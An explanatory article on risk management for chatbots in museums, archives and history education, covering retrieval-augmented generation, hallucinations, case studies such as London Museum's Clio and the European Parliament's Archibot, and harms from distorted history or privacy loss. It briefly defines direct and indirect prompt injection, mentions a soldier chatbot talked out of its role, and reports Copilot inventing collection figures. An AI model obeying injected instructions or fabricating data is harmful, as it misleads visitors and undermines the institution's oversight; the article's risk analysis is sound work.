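# Risk management for chatbots in museums, archives and history education

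## What museum and archive chatbots do and how they can cause harm

Museum and archive chatbots are programs that answer the public's questions in ordinary language about collections, exhibitions and people of the past. Museums have tried them since at least 2002. Most of the recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that produces replies by predicting what text is likely to come next. Some chatbots give opening hours and describe objects, while others speak as a dead painter, a medieval statue or a worker on strike. Visitors reach them by phone, on a website, at a screen in the gallery or, at the Dalí Museum in Florida, through a lobster-shaped telephone.

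A wrong date for a vase does little damage, but a wrong statement about a massacre or a careless reply to a visitor in distress can do a lot of harm. The same chatbot may receive both kinds of question within a minute.

### From a visitor's question to an answer

On 6 July 2026 the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York (the Met) opened Town Square AI, a system that lets visitors talk with four sculptures in its medieval gallery. *How The Metropolitan Museum of Art Designed a Conversation*, by Ask Mona, the company that designed the system with the museum, includes an exchange from 13 October 2026. A visitor asked the figure of Balthazar, one of the three kings of the Christmas story, "Are you an African prince?" The system replied that the figure was a maple sculpture from late medieval Germany representing an African king, known in some traditions as Balthazar. It mentioned the golden spikes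 on the white turban and offered to say more about the other two kings in the room.

Visitors scan a code on the sculpture's label to open a page on their phones, where they can type or speak in English, French, Spanish or Chinese.

Before the question reaches the model, software puts the operator's hidden instructions, called the system prompt, in front of it. The Balthazar reply shows roughly what these instructions have to cover. The chatbot speaks as the sculpture, not as the king, names a detail the visitor can look at, and suggests where to go next. Ask Mona describes all three as deliberate choices.

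The facts come from a knowledge base, which is the set of documents or records an institution selects for its chatbot to use. A common way to use one is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software computes an embedding for it, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and sends them with the system prompt and the question to the model, which writes the reply.

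According to Ask Mona, the Met's curatorial teams prepared and approved the content, and the chatbot shares nothing else. This is a strong claim by a supplier about its own product. Retrieval does not remove what the model learned in training about kings, turbans and Germany. Retrieving good passages makes a good answer likely, but the model can still add a sentence that is not based on them. A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources.

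Institutions rely on the model's own knowledge to different degrees. The London Transport Museum has a talking poster that runs on GPT-realtime, an OpenAI model for spoken conversation, and retrieves information from documents that curators wrote. MuseumNext, a publisher for museum professionals, describes this principle as using language models "for language, not for knowledge". A prototype that the Met tested with visitors deliberately combines the model's general knowledge with the museum's collection. The visitor enters a book or film, such as *Cinderella*, Google's model Gemini writes a short description of the story from general knowledge, and a search of the collection finds artworks to match. If Gemini gets the story wrong, the visitor sees some poorly matched artworks, which is a much less serious error than a false statement about one of them.

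A scope restriction is any measure that keeps a chatbot to its intended subject. A false refusal occurs when that restriction makes the chatbot decline a question it should have answered. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow someone else's instructions instead of the operator's. A visitor who tells Balthazar to forget the Middle Ages and write a cover letter is attempting direct prompt injection. Hiding the same instruction in a document that the museum then loads into the knowledge base would be indirect prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user's successful attempt to make a chatbot drop its restrictions. Expert review is a check of sources, answers or conversation records by people who know the subject, such as curators, archivists and historians. Approving the content in advance, as the Met's curators did, covers only the sources.

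### Collection guides and character chatbots

*If These Walls Could Talk* (Løvlie, 2026) divides museum chatbots into those that give access to information and those that play a role. A collection guide answers questions about holdings or exhibitions in the institution's voice, while a character chatbot speaks as a person, object or invented figure from the past.

*Deep Dive the Museum*, a collection guide from New Zealand's national museum, Te Papa, replies with fairly long descriptions and links to the online catalogue. It can also talk like a pirate if a visitor asks. Løvlie, who designs and studies museum installations at the IT University of Copenhagen, also tried the pirate request on a character chatbot playing a mummified animal on *The Living Museum*, a website that lets users chat with artefacts from the British Museum. It declined, saying it was "far too dignified a sacred feline".

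Character chatbots are harder to check than collection guides. A curator can check most of what a guide says against a catalogue, but people ask characters about things no catalogue holds. At the Workers Museum in Copenhagen, Løvlie's student Maria Padilla Engstrøm gave a voice to a mannequin of a striking nineteenth-century worker, and test users asked about his favourite dish and whether he had pets. A character chatbot can only invent answers to such questions or refuse to answer. In hidden instructions, Engstrøm told the chatbot to refuse when the museum's materials held no answer, but both visitors and staff liked it better the less she restricted it. It also frequently strayed from those instructions, so the restrictions made it less appealing without making it reliable.

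The Met's sculpture characters fall somewhere in between. A character that is openly a piece of carved maple can discuss its restoration and provenance, which the museum has records of, and there is less need to invent a king's thoughts and feelings.

### From scripted answers to language models

In 2002, Milan's Leonardo da Vinci science museum set out to let website users chat with Leonardo. A software agency and a couple of university students spent six months on the knowledge base. The chatbot long predated LLMs and used rules to match users' words to prepared material. Stefania Boiano and Giuliano Gaia, who worked in the museum's digital department at the time, call the project a failure in MuseumNext's *3 Lessons learnt from Building our first Museum Chatbot… 15 years ago!*. The chatbot was "too easy to fool", and users soon lost interest. One lesson Boiano and Gaia drew, which museums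 have mostly ignored, was to avoid mimicking a real person. They say the name Leonardo raised expectations no program could meet, whereas people forgive an invented character's faults.

In 2017 the Anne Frank House in Amsterdam worked with Facebook to launch a Messenger chatbot that offered everything from practical information to Anne Frank's whole story. Løvlie writes that, judging by the museum's marketing, the chatbot did not speak as Anne. The same year, the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art started a simpler service that answered a texted word or emoji with a picture from the collection.

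OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and characters that could hold an open conversation soon followed. The Musée d'Orsay in Paris showed *Bonjour Vincent*, a simulated Van Gogh, in 2023, and the Dalí Museum introduced *Ask Dalí* in 2024. That same year, the Met and OpenAI let visitors to a fashion exhibition chat by text with Natalie Potter, the wearer of a wedding dress on display. GovTech's *Where is ChatGPT being used to enhance a museum exhibit* describes her as a fictional woman from the 1930s, but Løvlie describes her as a famous socialite who wore the dress.

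By 2026 the Met had several projects underway. Eight days after Town Square AI opened, Hollein and Sood announced two more with Google in *Explore The Met in new ways with generative AI* (2026). These were Art Aura and the results of technologist Julia Daser's six-month residency. Art Aura is a discovery tool more than a chatbot. Users drag artworks, styles or phrases into a zone on the screen, and the program finds related works by comparing embeddings. It also learns the user's preferences and creates a portrait of their taste, according to Google Arts & Culture's *Art Aura* (2026).

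The residency produced more than 20 prototypes. By the Met's account, a typical week went from a concept on Monday to a working program by Wednesday and a trial with visitors on Thursday. Visitors liked ideas that needed AI, such as content in dozens of languages, and were sceptical of the rest. The Met had noticed more and more visitors using AI to navigate the building, but in its own trials, described in its *Museum Navigation with AI*, AI struggled to map routes, so the team turned to suggesting what to see. At a separate event, the Met gave outside participants about five hours to build something from its Asian art galleries. Curators who need weeks to approve a knowledge base will have trouble keeping up with these schedules. The residency's findings cover what visitors enjoyed and used, not how often the answers were right.

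*Turning cultural artifacts into interactive learning companions* (Salway, 2026) introduced Google's Talking Museum in September 2026. It runs on Gemini and lets people chat with more than 190 artefacts shown as 3D models. Google's *Art, science, travel* describes an earlier feature, Art Chat, which answered questions during explainer videos.

Visitors to Versailles can talk with the garden statues, according to OpenAI's *Sparking cultural curiosity*. ArtsWave's *The Mona Lisa Has Entered the Chat* mentions a talking Eleanor of Castile, the medieval queen, at Leeds Castle in England. Orfanidou (2026), in *Μπορεί ένας πίνακας να μιλήσει;* ("Can a painting speak?"), reports on a chatbot of Madame de Pompadour, Louis XV's mistress, at the Harvard Art Museums.

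The table lists the deployments with the best documentation. A dash means that nobody has reported the detail.

| Deployment | Date | Type | Source material | What went wrong | Account from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leonardo, science museum, Milan | 2002 | Character (scripted) | Knowledge base by students and a software agency | Easy to fool; users lost interest | Its makers, in MuseumNext |
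| Messenger chatbot, Anne Frank House | 2017 | Collection guide | Practical information and Anne Frank's story | – | Løvlie, from marketing material |
| *Deep Dive the Museum*, Te Papa | 2024 | Collection guide | Museum's collections | Long answers that not every visitor will read | Løvlie, from use |
| *Chat with Natalie*, the Met | 2024 | Character | – | Reports conflict on whether she existed | GovTech; Løvlie |
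| *Ask Dalí*, Dalí Museum | 2024 | Character | Archival audio, for the voice | – | Løvlie, from museum material |
| Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen, National Gallery of Denmark | 2024 | Character | Curated sources, through RAG | Could not answer most questions visitors might ask | Løvlie |
| Striking worker, Workers Museum, Copenhagen | Published 2025 | Character (prototype) | Museum sources, later a novel | Strayed from instructions; refused harmless questions | Løvlie, co-author of the study |
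| Talking poster, London Transport Museum | By 2026 | Character | Curators' documents, through RAG | – | MuseumNext |
| Madame de Pompadour, Harvard Art Museums | Reported July 2026 | Character | – | – | Orfanidou |
| Town Square AI, the Met | July 2026 | Character (sculptures) | Content approved by curators | – | Ask Mona, the supplier |
| Talking Museum, Google | September 2026 | Character (objects) | – | – | Salway, of Google |

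The dashes in the fifth column are weak evidence of success, because accounts by a researcher, a critic or a candid former employee report failures, while those from the supplier or the museum's publicity report none.

### The kinds of harm

False facts from chatbots harm visitors first, and some of these facts concern the visit itself. *What is AI telling visitors about your museum?* (Young, 2026), a Museums Association guide, explains how museums can check that AI tools give the right opening times, prices and access information. A wheelchair user who is wrongly told that an entrance has no steps can lose a day on the trip. A museum can correct its own chatbot in minutes, but it has much less control over a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, that repeats last year's prices.

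Errors about history are harder to catch. Løvlie cites a 2022 test in which the largest version of GPT-3, asked what happens if you break a mirror, replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. GPT-3 is several generations old, and its error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The example is still relevant because models learn from text, and history is full of legends that people have written down more often than the facts. Institutions also can't count on visitors to point out errors. Løvlie and colleagues showed museum visitors a program that labelled objects in artworks. It labelled an image of open-heart surgery as a guitar and a spear as a flute. Many participants noticed nothing, and others began to doubt their own eyes. A wrong wall label stays up until somebody complains, but a wrong chatbot reply may be read by only one visitor. Unless the institution keeps conversation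 records and someone reads them, it is unlikely to learn of the error.

Distorted accounts of atrocities are a special case of false facts that harms survivors, descendants and the targeted community, including people who never visited the museum. A chatbot can get a death toll wrong, present a settled question as an open one, or leave a perpetrator's excuses unchallenged because it is playing the perpetrator. Løvlie proposes, as satire, that history museums might let visitors argue with a chatbot playing a slave-owner who defends slavery or a white South African of the 1970s who defends apartheid, and concedes that such work may offend. The proposal has a respectable educational purpose, since people learn to recognise a rhetoric by encountering it. But an LLM's replies vary from one conversation to the next, and Løvlie doubts that a chatbot can reliably signal that its character is unreliable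 without breaking the role. Deniers can circulate a screenshot of one bad reply, with the museum's name on it, for years after the museum has switched the chatbot off.

Old records cause a less obvious problem. Earlier cataloguers described people in the vocabulary of their time, including slurs, and institutions keep those descriptions as historical evidence. Readers of a catalogue card can see that the wording is old, but a chatbot may repeat it in a friendly, modern tone, as if the museum endorsed it. This insults the people described and others who share their identity. The Balthazar exchange involved a mild version of this risk. Museum labels long called that sculpture an "African prince", but scholars now identify it as one of the Magi. If the knowledge base had held only the old label, the chatbot would probably have answered yes. Curators can annotate or replace an outdated passage,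 but that doesn't help people who have already read it.

A chatbot can distress individual visitors. Someone recently bereaved might ask a simulated dead person about dying, or a grandchild of refugees might get a breezy summary of the camp where the family died. A human guide would see the visitor's face and change course, but a chatbot has only the text to go on. Staff may be close enough to help in a gallery, but not when the visitor is using the chatbot at home. How long the distress lasts depends far more on the person than on the program.

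Privacy loss is the hardest harm for institutions to undo, because nobody can take back information that has already spread. *A.I. tour guide can plug the gift shop mid-tour* (Schrader, 2026) reported that World Retina, the maker of the Guida app, told American museums the app can track visitors and promote shop items during a tour. Prices start at $500 a month for small museums, so institutions without a privacy officer can afford it. Art Aura's portrait of a user's taste seems harmless by comparison. Open-ended conversation reveals more, because people tell an archive's chatbot about an adoption, an illness in the family or a grandfather's party membership. This information often concerns relatives who never used the chatbot.

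Ridicule mainly hurts the institution and its staff. When the National Gallery of Denmark limited its simulation of the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen to curated sources, a Danish critic mocked the chatbot's "polite and profoundly bland answers", in Løvlie's translation. The State Library of Queensland had the opposite problem with Charlie, its simulated First World War soldier, when users talked the chatbot out of its role. Institutions usually recover from ridicule. Boiano and Gaia later built a chatbot game for Milan's house museums and call the outcome much more successful.

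### Why people call the setting low-stakes, and where that fails

Løvlie describes museum exhibitions as a "low-stakes environment" compared with those studied in research on people who would let ChatGPT diagnose their illnesses, and in military simulations where participants relied on AI to decide whether to kill a suspected enemy. The description is fair, because nobody takes a drug or fires a weapon based on what a museum exhibit tells them. Visitors can also walk away, and institutions can withdraw an exhibit overnight without cutting anyone off from a service they need. Institutions also employ people who are better sources on the subject than the model.

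Nearly everyone will ask a museum's chatbot low-risk questions, such as where the toilets are or how the gilding was done, but the damage comes from the exceptions. Visitors can ask anything, so a museum that rates the whole installation as low-risk because of the average question has not planned for the questions that cause harm.

Genocide is the clearest case in which a small factual error can do serious harm. If a memorial's chatbot makes an error that would embarrass a design museum, people who deny that the killings happened can use it to support their claims, and they will quote the memorial by name.

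Chatbots that play historical figures may also have to respond to questions about suicide. Anyone who builds a Van Gogh chatbot has to expect questions about his death, some of them from people who are considering suicide themselves. An eloquent reply about despair, given in character, might be historically defensible and still be the wrong thing to say to that visitor. Curators are not trained to respond to people at risk of suicide, and few museums have a clinician who can advise them on what the chatbot should say.

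Children are often the intended audience. Løvlie points out that funders like new technology in museums partly because they hope it will reach young people. Children have less background knowledge to help them catch errors, and they may not understand that a chatbot playing a queen is making up its replies as it goes. School groups also haven't chosen to come, which weakens the argument that visitors can walk away.

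A chatbot that plays a historical person can also harm that person's living descendants. Nobody alive can speak for Balthazar's family. But a woman who married around 1930 may well have grandchildren, so if Natalie Potter was a real person, her descendants could visit the exhibition and hear the chatbot express opinions she never held. Museums can trace relatives and consult them before an exhibition opens. After it opens, they can withdraw the character and apologise, but they cannot reach every visitor who has already talked to it.

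## Answering from catalogues and archives

London Museum, which covers the history of the city, put a collection guide called Clio 1.0 on its website on 23 July 2025. Visitors can ask whether the museum has any Roman jewellery or how many people died in the Great Fire, and Clio replies in a few paragraphs, with related pages listed underneath. Few institutions have published as much about a chatbot's faults as London Museum. *Introducing our conversational search agent* (2025), by Trish Thomas, the museum's head of digital innovation, lists what Clio does well and badly. Her longer article, *London Museum's Conversational Search*, explains how the museum and its contractors built it.

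Thomas dates the start of the work to December 2025, which must be a slip because the launch was five months earlier. She also recalls that prototyping began just as the Chinese model DeepSeek was getting media attention, which suggests the winter of 2024–25.

Clio appears as a pop-up on every object page, London story and blog post. The museum considered putting it beside the collections search, but much of its web traffic goes from search engines straight to pages deep inside the site. Someone looking at a 1958 photograph of a salesman in Billingsgate fish market can ask about "the photographer" without knowing their name. Thomas told Hardaker (2025), in *'Innovation under the bonnet'*, that conversations averaged about four exchanges. The longest, about Irish identity, had 98.

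### From a record to an answer

Clio uses two models. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small computes the embeddings, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 writes the replies.

Museum records are easy to split into passages because they are often short enough to be one passage each, but archives hold long documents. Ludovic Delépine's *Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (2025) describes in unusual detail Archibot, a public chatbot run by the European Parliament's archives. Its software divides each document into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). Because the passages overlap, a sentence cut off at the end of one will usually appear whole in the next. If passages are too long, they mix several subjects and their embeddings don't match any query well. Short passages lose context, so one that says "he resigned" is useless if the name was in the paragraph before.

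Each passage's embedding has 1,024 numbers, and Archibot stores it with details such as the document's title, year and reference number. To compare it with the embedding of a question, Archibot uses cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows point the same way. For a question q and a passage p with n numbers each:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ) / (√(q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²))

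If embeddings had only three numbers, a question about Roman jewellery might be (3, 4, 0), the record of a gold earring (4, 3, 0) and the record of a Roman road (0, 3, 4). Each has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25. The earring scores (3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. The road scores (3×0 + 4×3 + 0×4) / (5×5) = 12/25 = 0.48, so the earring ranks first.

A passage can score high for similarity to a question without answering it. *HistoRAG* (Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann, 2026) compared similarity with relevance using a collection of 102,189 articles from the German news magazine *Der Spiegel*. An LLM rated how relevant each retrieved passage was to a historian's research question. Its ratings agreed only weakly with the similarity scores, with a rank correlation of 0.275 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). Because the relevance ratings also came from a model, the correlation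 measures how far two programs agree but doesn't show how often either was wrong.

Archibot therefore uses keyword search as well as embeddings. It merges the 10 best keyword results with the 20 best embedding results, and another program scores them again. Archibot keeps at most eight and drops any that score less than 40% of the top score.

Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *A Preliminary Study of RAG for Taiwanese Historical Archives*, gave their writing model the top five passages and told it to use only those. Archibot's makers also set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero. This makes replies more repeatable, but a model can still repeat the same mistake every time.

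The last step is to link the answer to its sources, which the software can do because it knows which passages it sent.

When choosing a model to write its chatbot's answers, London Museum compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had just come out, with the smaller Haiku 3 and Haiku 3.5. Thomas found Sonnet slicker from the start, but the Haiku models did surprisingly well once staff had worked more on the prompts, and they were considerably cheaper to run. Choosing a smaller model makes sense for a chatbot that mainly rewrites passages it has been given. But Thomas gives no error rates, so nobody outside the museum can tell how much accuracy it gave up to save money. A larger model would not have helped with most of the faults below, which come from the records or the search.

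### What Clio gets wrong

Clio is bad at counting, so Thomas advises visitors to use the ordinary collections search for questions such as how many pilgrim badges the museum has. If a museum has several hundred badges and the retrieval software passes eight records to the model, the model can only give the right total if one of those records includes it.

The ordinary search is also better for finding an object by its number. An embedding represents meaning, and an object number has almost none. Two numbers that differ by one digit can have nearly identical embeddings even when they belong to unrelated objects, such as a teapot and a sword.

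Sending visitors to the other search box works if they read the advice. The V&A (2025), London's museum of art and design, is instead trying a service that lets outside AI applications such as ChatGPT query its collections database directly. A database can look up a number exactly, and many can count records. The V&A expects fewer hallucinations but has published no measurements, and the model can still send the database the wrong query.

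Dates are a problem because cataloguers have written them in so many ways. In Thomas's example, the records might place an object from 1780–1799 in the Hanoverian period, the Georgian period, the 18th century or the "Eighteenth century". These labels don't all cover the same years, although Thomas says they mean the same thing and that it will take time to train the model to understand this. She dates the Hanoverian period from 1714 to 1837, so a "Hanoverian" snuffbox may be fifty years too early for a visitor who wants the 1780s. A chatbot that treated the labels as equivalent would give answers that the records don't support. It would be safer to store an earliest and a latest year for each object and let ordinary software compare them.

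Clio can also lose details that are correct in the record, because it paraphrases. The museum warns that it may simplify or round dates, titles and materials. For the same reason, Thomas tells anyone who wants the museum's position on an issue to read the policy itself. Clio can answer a repeated question differently, which Thomas says is because it takes the earlier conversation into account.

Older records contain offensive and outdated terms, and Clio may repeat them. The museum's staff try to prevent this through the prompt. That may protect a visitor from a slur, but it doesn't help with search, and a visitor who uses a modern term may still not find a record that uses the terms of 1920. Someone researching the history of cataloguing may also need the exact wording that Clio has replaced.

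The museum's database lists some people by first name and surname and others the opposite way round, and in testing Clio also failed to recognise that "Trish Thomas" and "Thomas Trish" were the same person. Thomas calls this the "reversal curse", but in the research literature the term refers to a model learning "A is B" without learning "B is A". It comes from *The Reversal Curse* (2023), by Berglund, Tong and colleagues, who gave models further training on invented facts about invented celebrities. One of the training sentences, quoted in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), was "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description, a model trained on such sentences was no more likely to produce the right name than random words. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by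 also training models on reversed text that kept names intact.

Clio's problem arises when the search compares two ways of writing one name, and has nothing to do with what a model learned in training. Thomas explains it by numbering the first name 1 and the surname 2, so that one order becomes 12 and the other 21. Real embeddings would normally give the two versions similar lists of numbers, but in a collection with many people called Thomas, a small difference may be enough to put the wrong one first.

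Reverse training would not fix this, but the museum can fix it itself. For version 2.0, it plans to supplement the embeddings with the people authority in its database, a controlled list that identifies each person. A museum that took the label "reversal curse" literally might wait for a better language model instead of using the list it already has.

### Does Clio use only the museum's data?

Thomas's launch post says that Clio "uses only London Museum's trusted data" and that its answers are therefore "always credible". Her longer article says, more carefully, that the model has had broad training and that the museum restricts the responses by supplying only its own data as context.

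As with the Met's sculptures, the restriction covers only what the museum sends the model, not what the model learned in training. Haiku 3.5 needs that training to write about suffragettes, and the training includes a great deal about them. Telling the model to use only the museum's material helps, but it may still add a date it learned in training.

As an example, Thomas says that if a visitor asks Clio what the point of museums is, it will probably give "an existential answer" that may not represent the museum's views. Object records offer little material for such an answer, so much of it presumably comes from general training.

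In experiments elsewhere, models have gone beyond the data they were given, sometimes because the user asked them to. At the Museum of Cornish Life, the archaeologist Tom Goskar loaded 129 catalogue records about dairying into ChatGPT. *Talking to the Museum of Cornish Life catalogue* reports that when he asked for more about objects with brief entries, ChatGPT combined the record with general knowledge. Goskar wanted this and checked the results, but a visitor reading the same text could not have told which parts came from the museum.

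A clearer failure occurred at Te Papa, where the collections data manager, Gareth Watkins, prepared a report of figures about the collections for staff to question through Microsoft's Copilot. The report included instructions for the model to use only the information supplied and to say when it couldn't answer. In *Turning collections data checks into an AI conversation*, Watkins describes asking for an infographic of the items on display in each collection. The numbers for birds, art and plants were right, but Copilot also added numbers for Performing Arts, Military History and Textiles, although the museum has no collections by those names. Copilot's explanation was that image generation was a separate step that had filled gaps with plausible content. A model's account of its own mistakes is weak evidence, but Watkins got better results when he settled the exact text and figures before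 asking for the picture.

Better preparation of the source pages reduces such errors. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Web Archives* (2025), Corey Davis of the University of Victoria Libraries in Canada compares two RAG systems on thousands of archived pages from a fan wiki about the cartoon *Bob's Burgers*. One was WARC-GPT, a free tool from Harvard, with its standard settings. Davis built the other, which removed menus, scripts and other clutter from the pages before computing the embeddings. The cleaning shrank the index from about 10 gigabytes to 240 megabytes and, with faster hardware settings, cut processing from about a week to a few hours. The cleaner system was better at finding details buried in a single page. Its system prompt told it to say when it couldn't find something instead of guessing, and it often did, though it sometimes guessed anyway. Davis gives no error rates,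 and the two systems used different writing models, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cleaning alone.

Delépine's claim that RAG avoids the hallucination problem is therefore too strong. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, obtained documents about the European Parliament's own tests, which used 30 questions in French. ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) highlights an answer that named a first president as "Robert Schuman 7". ICCL suggests that the model had memorised the address of a Brussels café.

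The example is less damning than it looks, because ICCL first describes the question as being about the European Commission and then as being about the Parliament. In 1958 Schuman became the first president of the assembly that is now the Parliament, so if the question was about the Parliament, the name is defensible and only the 7 is wrong. A stray reference number in a retrieved passage is as plausible a source for the 7 as a café. Nobody can tell whether the fault lay in the training, the source or the search without seeing the passages the software retrieved.

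London Museum could test its claim by asking Clio for well-known facts that its data doesn't contain. Declining to answer would support the claim, while a correct answer would refute it, even though a visitor would be satisfied with that answer.

### Te Papa's experiments with thin records

Models have more room to produce false details when records are sparse. Te Papa has more than a million collection items and over 150 years of records, and its staff have blogged about several attempts to use LLMs on them.

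The collection guide *Deep Dive the Museum* began as Watkins's experiment in linking ChatGPT to the museum's public data. ChatGPT sends search terms to the museum's existing catalogue service, rather than comparing embeddings, and summarises the results. Watkins found that ChatGPT handled the records better when he joined their separate fields, such as title, description and date, into one block of text.

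A search for "mollusca" then returned hundreds of items from the catalogue, but ChatGPT reported no results because their text used "molluscs" instead. Watkins solved this by instructing ChatGPT to treat everything the catalogue returned as relevant, even if the search term was missing. The drawback is that ChatGPT is also instructed to accept the catalogue's bad matches. He later had ChatGPT add related words before searching, so that "Rita Angus" became "Rita Angus New Zealand artist paintings art".

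Watkins and the curator Katie Cooper also tried using AI to fill the gaps in the catalogue. About 900 silversmiths' and jewellers' tools had photographs but no published descriptions, according to Glean Report's *Experimental projects with generative AI*. For a first batch of 100 objects, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions from photographs and catalogue data in 15 minutes, for NZ$1.25. Te Papa's *Gen AI collection descriptions* (2025) reports that every description needed editing. In 80% the changes were minor, such as deleting a remark that a worn pattern book "carries an aura of history". The other 20% contained false information or details that staff had to verify against the database. During the pilot the model had misread a partly hidden inscription, "Scientific and Chem", as "Scientific and Clear", so staff began supplying inscriptions that a person had already checked.

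Checking took about two minutes per description, or more than three hours for the batch, compared with 15 minutes for the machine. Cooper still found it easier to cut a sentence than to write a whole description. The checks also revealed inconsistencies in the museum's own data, which staff corrected.

If Te Papa had skipped the checking, the invented details would have entered the catalogue. A chatbot drawing on that catalogue would retrieve them as the museum's own information and link to the record as proof, and its statement that it uses only the museum's data would still be accurate.

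*Can AI appraise Te Papa's public records?*, by Watkins and Twist, describes another trial, in which a model sorted the museum's historical paperwork into the legal classes that determine whether Te Papa keeps a record, destroys it or transfers it to the national archives. Watkins and Twist first tried matching words without AI, which failed partly because a word like "donation" could mean money or an object. An OpenAI model handled meaning better but confidently returned classes that did not exist. Simplifying the list of classes into a flat table helped, as did a script that rejected any invented class and made the model try again. Success rose to about 75%, and 1,000 records took 3.5 hours and cost about NZ$12. The museum decided against using the system. The script checked only that a class existed, so the model could still choose the wrong one, and confusing two similar-looking classes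 could send a record to the wrong institution.

### Reading damaged text

Museum cataloguers have usually looked at the object they describe, but archives hold far more pages than anyone could read, so their chatbots depend on text that software has extracted from scans. This process, optical character recognition (OCR), confuses similar letters, splits words and runs newspaper columns together. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) explains that these errors carry through to the answer. A misread name can stop the search from finding the right page. If the search does find it, the model receives the damaged text and may reproduce the mistake in a fluent sentence, without the garbling that would alert someone reading the raw transcription.

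An LLM can also correct the transcription beforehand, but because it predicts likely words, it may replace an unusual but correct surname with a common one.

For a French project, Bian, Puren and Cafiero (2026), in *TRACE*, measured how well different methods find sources in 3,386 documents from 1887. The documents come from parliamentary debates and two Paris newspapers, and contain many OCR errors. A historian helped validate the 1,752 test questions, each with a list of the documents a good search should find.

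TRACE breaks a question into smaller ones, each aimed at one type of source. It runs a keyword search and an embedding search for each smaller question, and a model then labels each passage found as accepted, rejected or held for later. If something is missing, TRACE searches again. The table shows the average percentage of the listed documents that appeared among the first ten results.

| Type of question | Number | Keyword search | Embedding search | TRACE |
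| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer in one document | 889 | 77.4 | 87.9 | 89.3 |
| Answer spread over several sources | 529 | 59.6 | 66.5 | 88.9 |
| Sources linked by a shared name | 142 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 75.0 |
| Comparison of viewpoints | 192 | 18.0 | 30.2 | 67.4 |
| All | 1,752 | 64.3 | 73.4 | 85.6 |

TRACE hardly improves on an ordinary embedding search for questions that one document can answer. It does much better when someone asks how two newspapers covered the same debate, which is a natural question for an archive. For questions like this, the ordinary search found fewer than a third of the relevant documents, and a chatbot using it would still write a confident comparison from whatever it retrieved.

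Bian and colleagues also traced why TRACE missed documents. Its searches never found 36.5% of the missed documents, and the model judged another 36.8% irrelevant after a search had found them. TRACE put the rest on hold and never accepted them, or ranked them below tenth place. Better searching alone would therefore solve only part of the problem. Only about 39% of the documents that TRACE accepted were on the lists, so a historian would still have many to discard.

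Each question cost about two US cents but took nearly three minutes of model time. Visitors in a gallery probably won't wait that long, though researchers can. The system has been open to 24 researchers at six institutions since March 2026. The test covers a single year and measures how well the system finds sources, not whether its written answers are accurate.

### What the archive does not hold

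A chatbot can only retrieve what someone has digitised. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* says Archibot opens up 2.1 million documents and cuts the time for search and analysis by 80%. Both figures come from the supplier, and the page does not explain how the saving was measured. Finn and Khosrowi (2025), in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of 'instant history'*, cite an earlier account in which each answer drew on at most ten documents from 75,000 quality-checked files, out of 1.5 million available. Users who believe they have searched the whole archive may take a lack of results as evidence that an event did not happen.

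For much of an archive, the only searchable text is the finding aid, an inventory of what is in each box. A typical entry might read "Correspondence with suppliers, 1911–1914, three folders". A chatbot can use that entry to identify which box to order, but not to find out what the suppliers wrote or whether the firm paid them. If asked about a strike in 1912, it may produce a plausible account that the entry doesn't support. Institutions that let a chatbot search finding aids should have it answer with a box number.

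General assistants also invent archival boxes. Hagley, a museum and library of business history in Delaware, warns in *AI for Archival Research?* that AI searches list items that don't exist or that staff haven't yet processed, and asks researchers to check its databases before relying on the results. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross raised a similar concern in December 2025 about believable but false archival references. The institutions don't run these tools, but their archivists still have to answer the resulting requests.

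Archives also have silences, meaning people and events that left few records because nobody in power thought them worth recording or keeping. Digitisation can deepen these silences because institutions choose what to scan, and search methods can deepen them too. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann searched *Der Spiegel* for early discussion of computers using terms from the 1970s. None of the top 50 passages came from the 1950s, when the magazine wrote about the "Elektronenhirn", or electronic brain. Combining the vocabulary of all three decades helped, but the years 1950–54 still supplied only 4.2% of the results, though they make up 10.9% of the collection. They therefore divide the period into equal spans and take the same number of passages from each, even if some match less well.

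Ordinary people's views can disappear in the same way. Readers' letters make up 11% of the *Spiegel* collection but only 3.9% of the articles that a search for computing terms found, probably because readers used everyday words. A chatbot relying on that search would present journalists' views of computers as those of Germans in general.

Institutions have good reason to withhold some material from a chatbot. Archives hold medical details, accusations and addresses of people who may still be alive, or whose children may be. In a reading room, finding these details takes effort because they are scattered across many folders, but a chatbot can collect everything about one person in a single reply. Te Papa's staff asked Amber Aranui, a curator of Māori knowledge, about the cultural and privacy risks of their records trial, and then withheld provenance notes and the names of associated people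 and places from the model. Withholding records protects privacy better than telling a chatbot to be discreet, because the chatbot can't retrieve what it doesn't have. The European Parliament relied partly on the argument that Claude's training teaches it to respect privacy, according to documents that ICCL obtained. ICCL says that the Parliament had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, which European law requires for high-risk uses of personal data.

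### Citing the exact document

Historians need to know which document supports a statement, and so do visitors who doubt it. The pages that Clio lists below its answers are suggestions for further reading. A related page about the Great Fire, for example, doesn't show where a death toll in the answer came from. Visitors who want links in the answer itself may have to ask for them.

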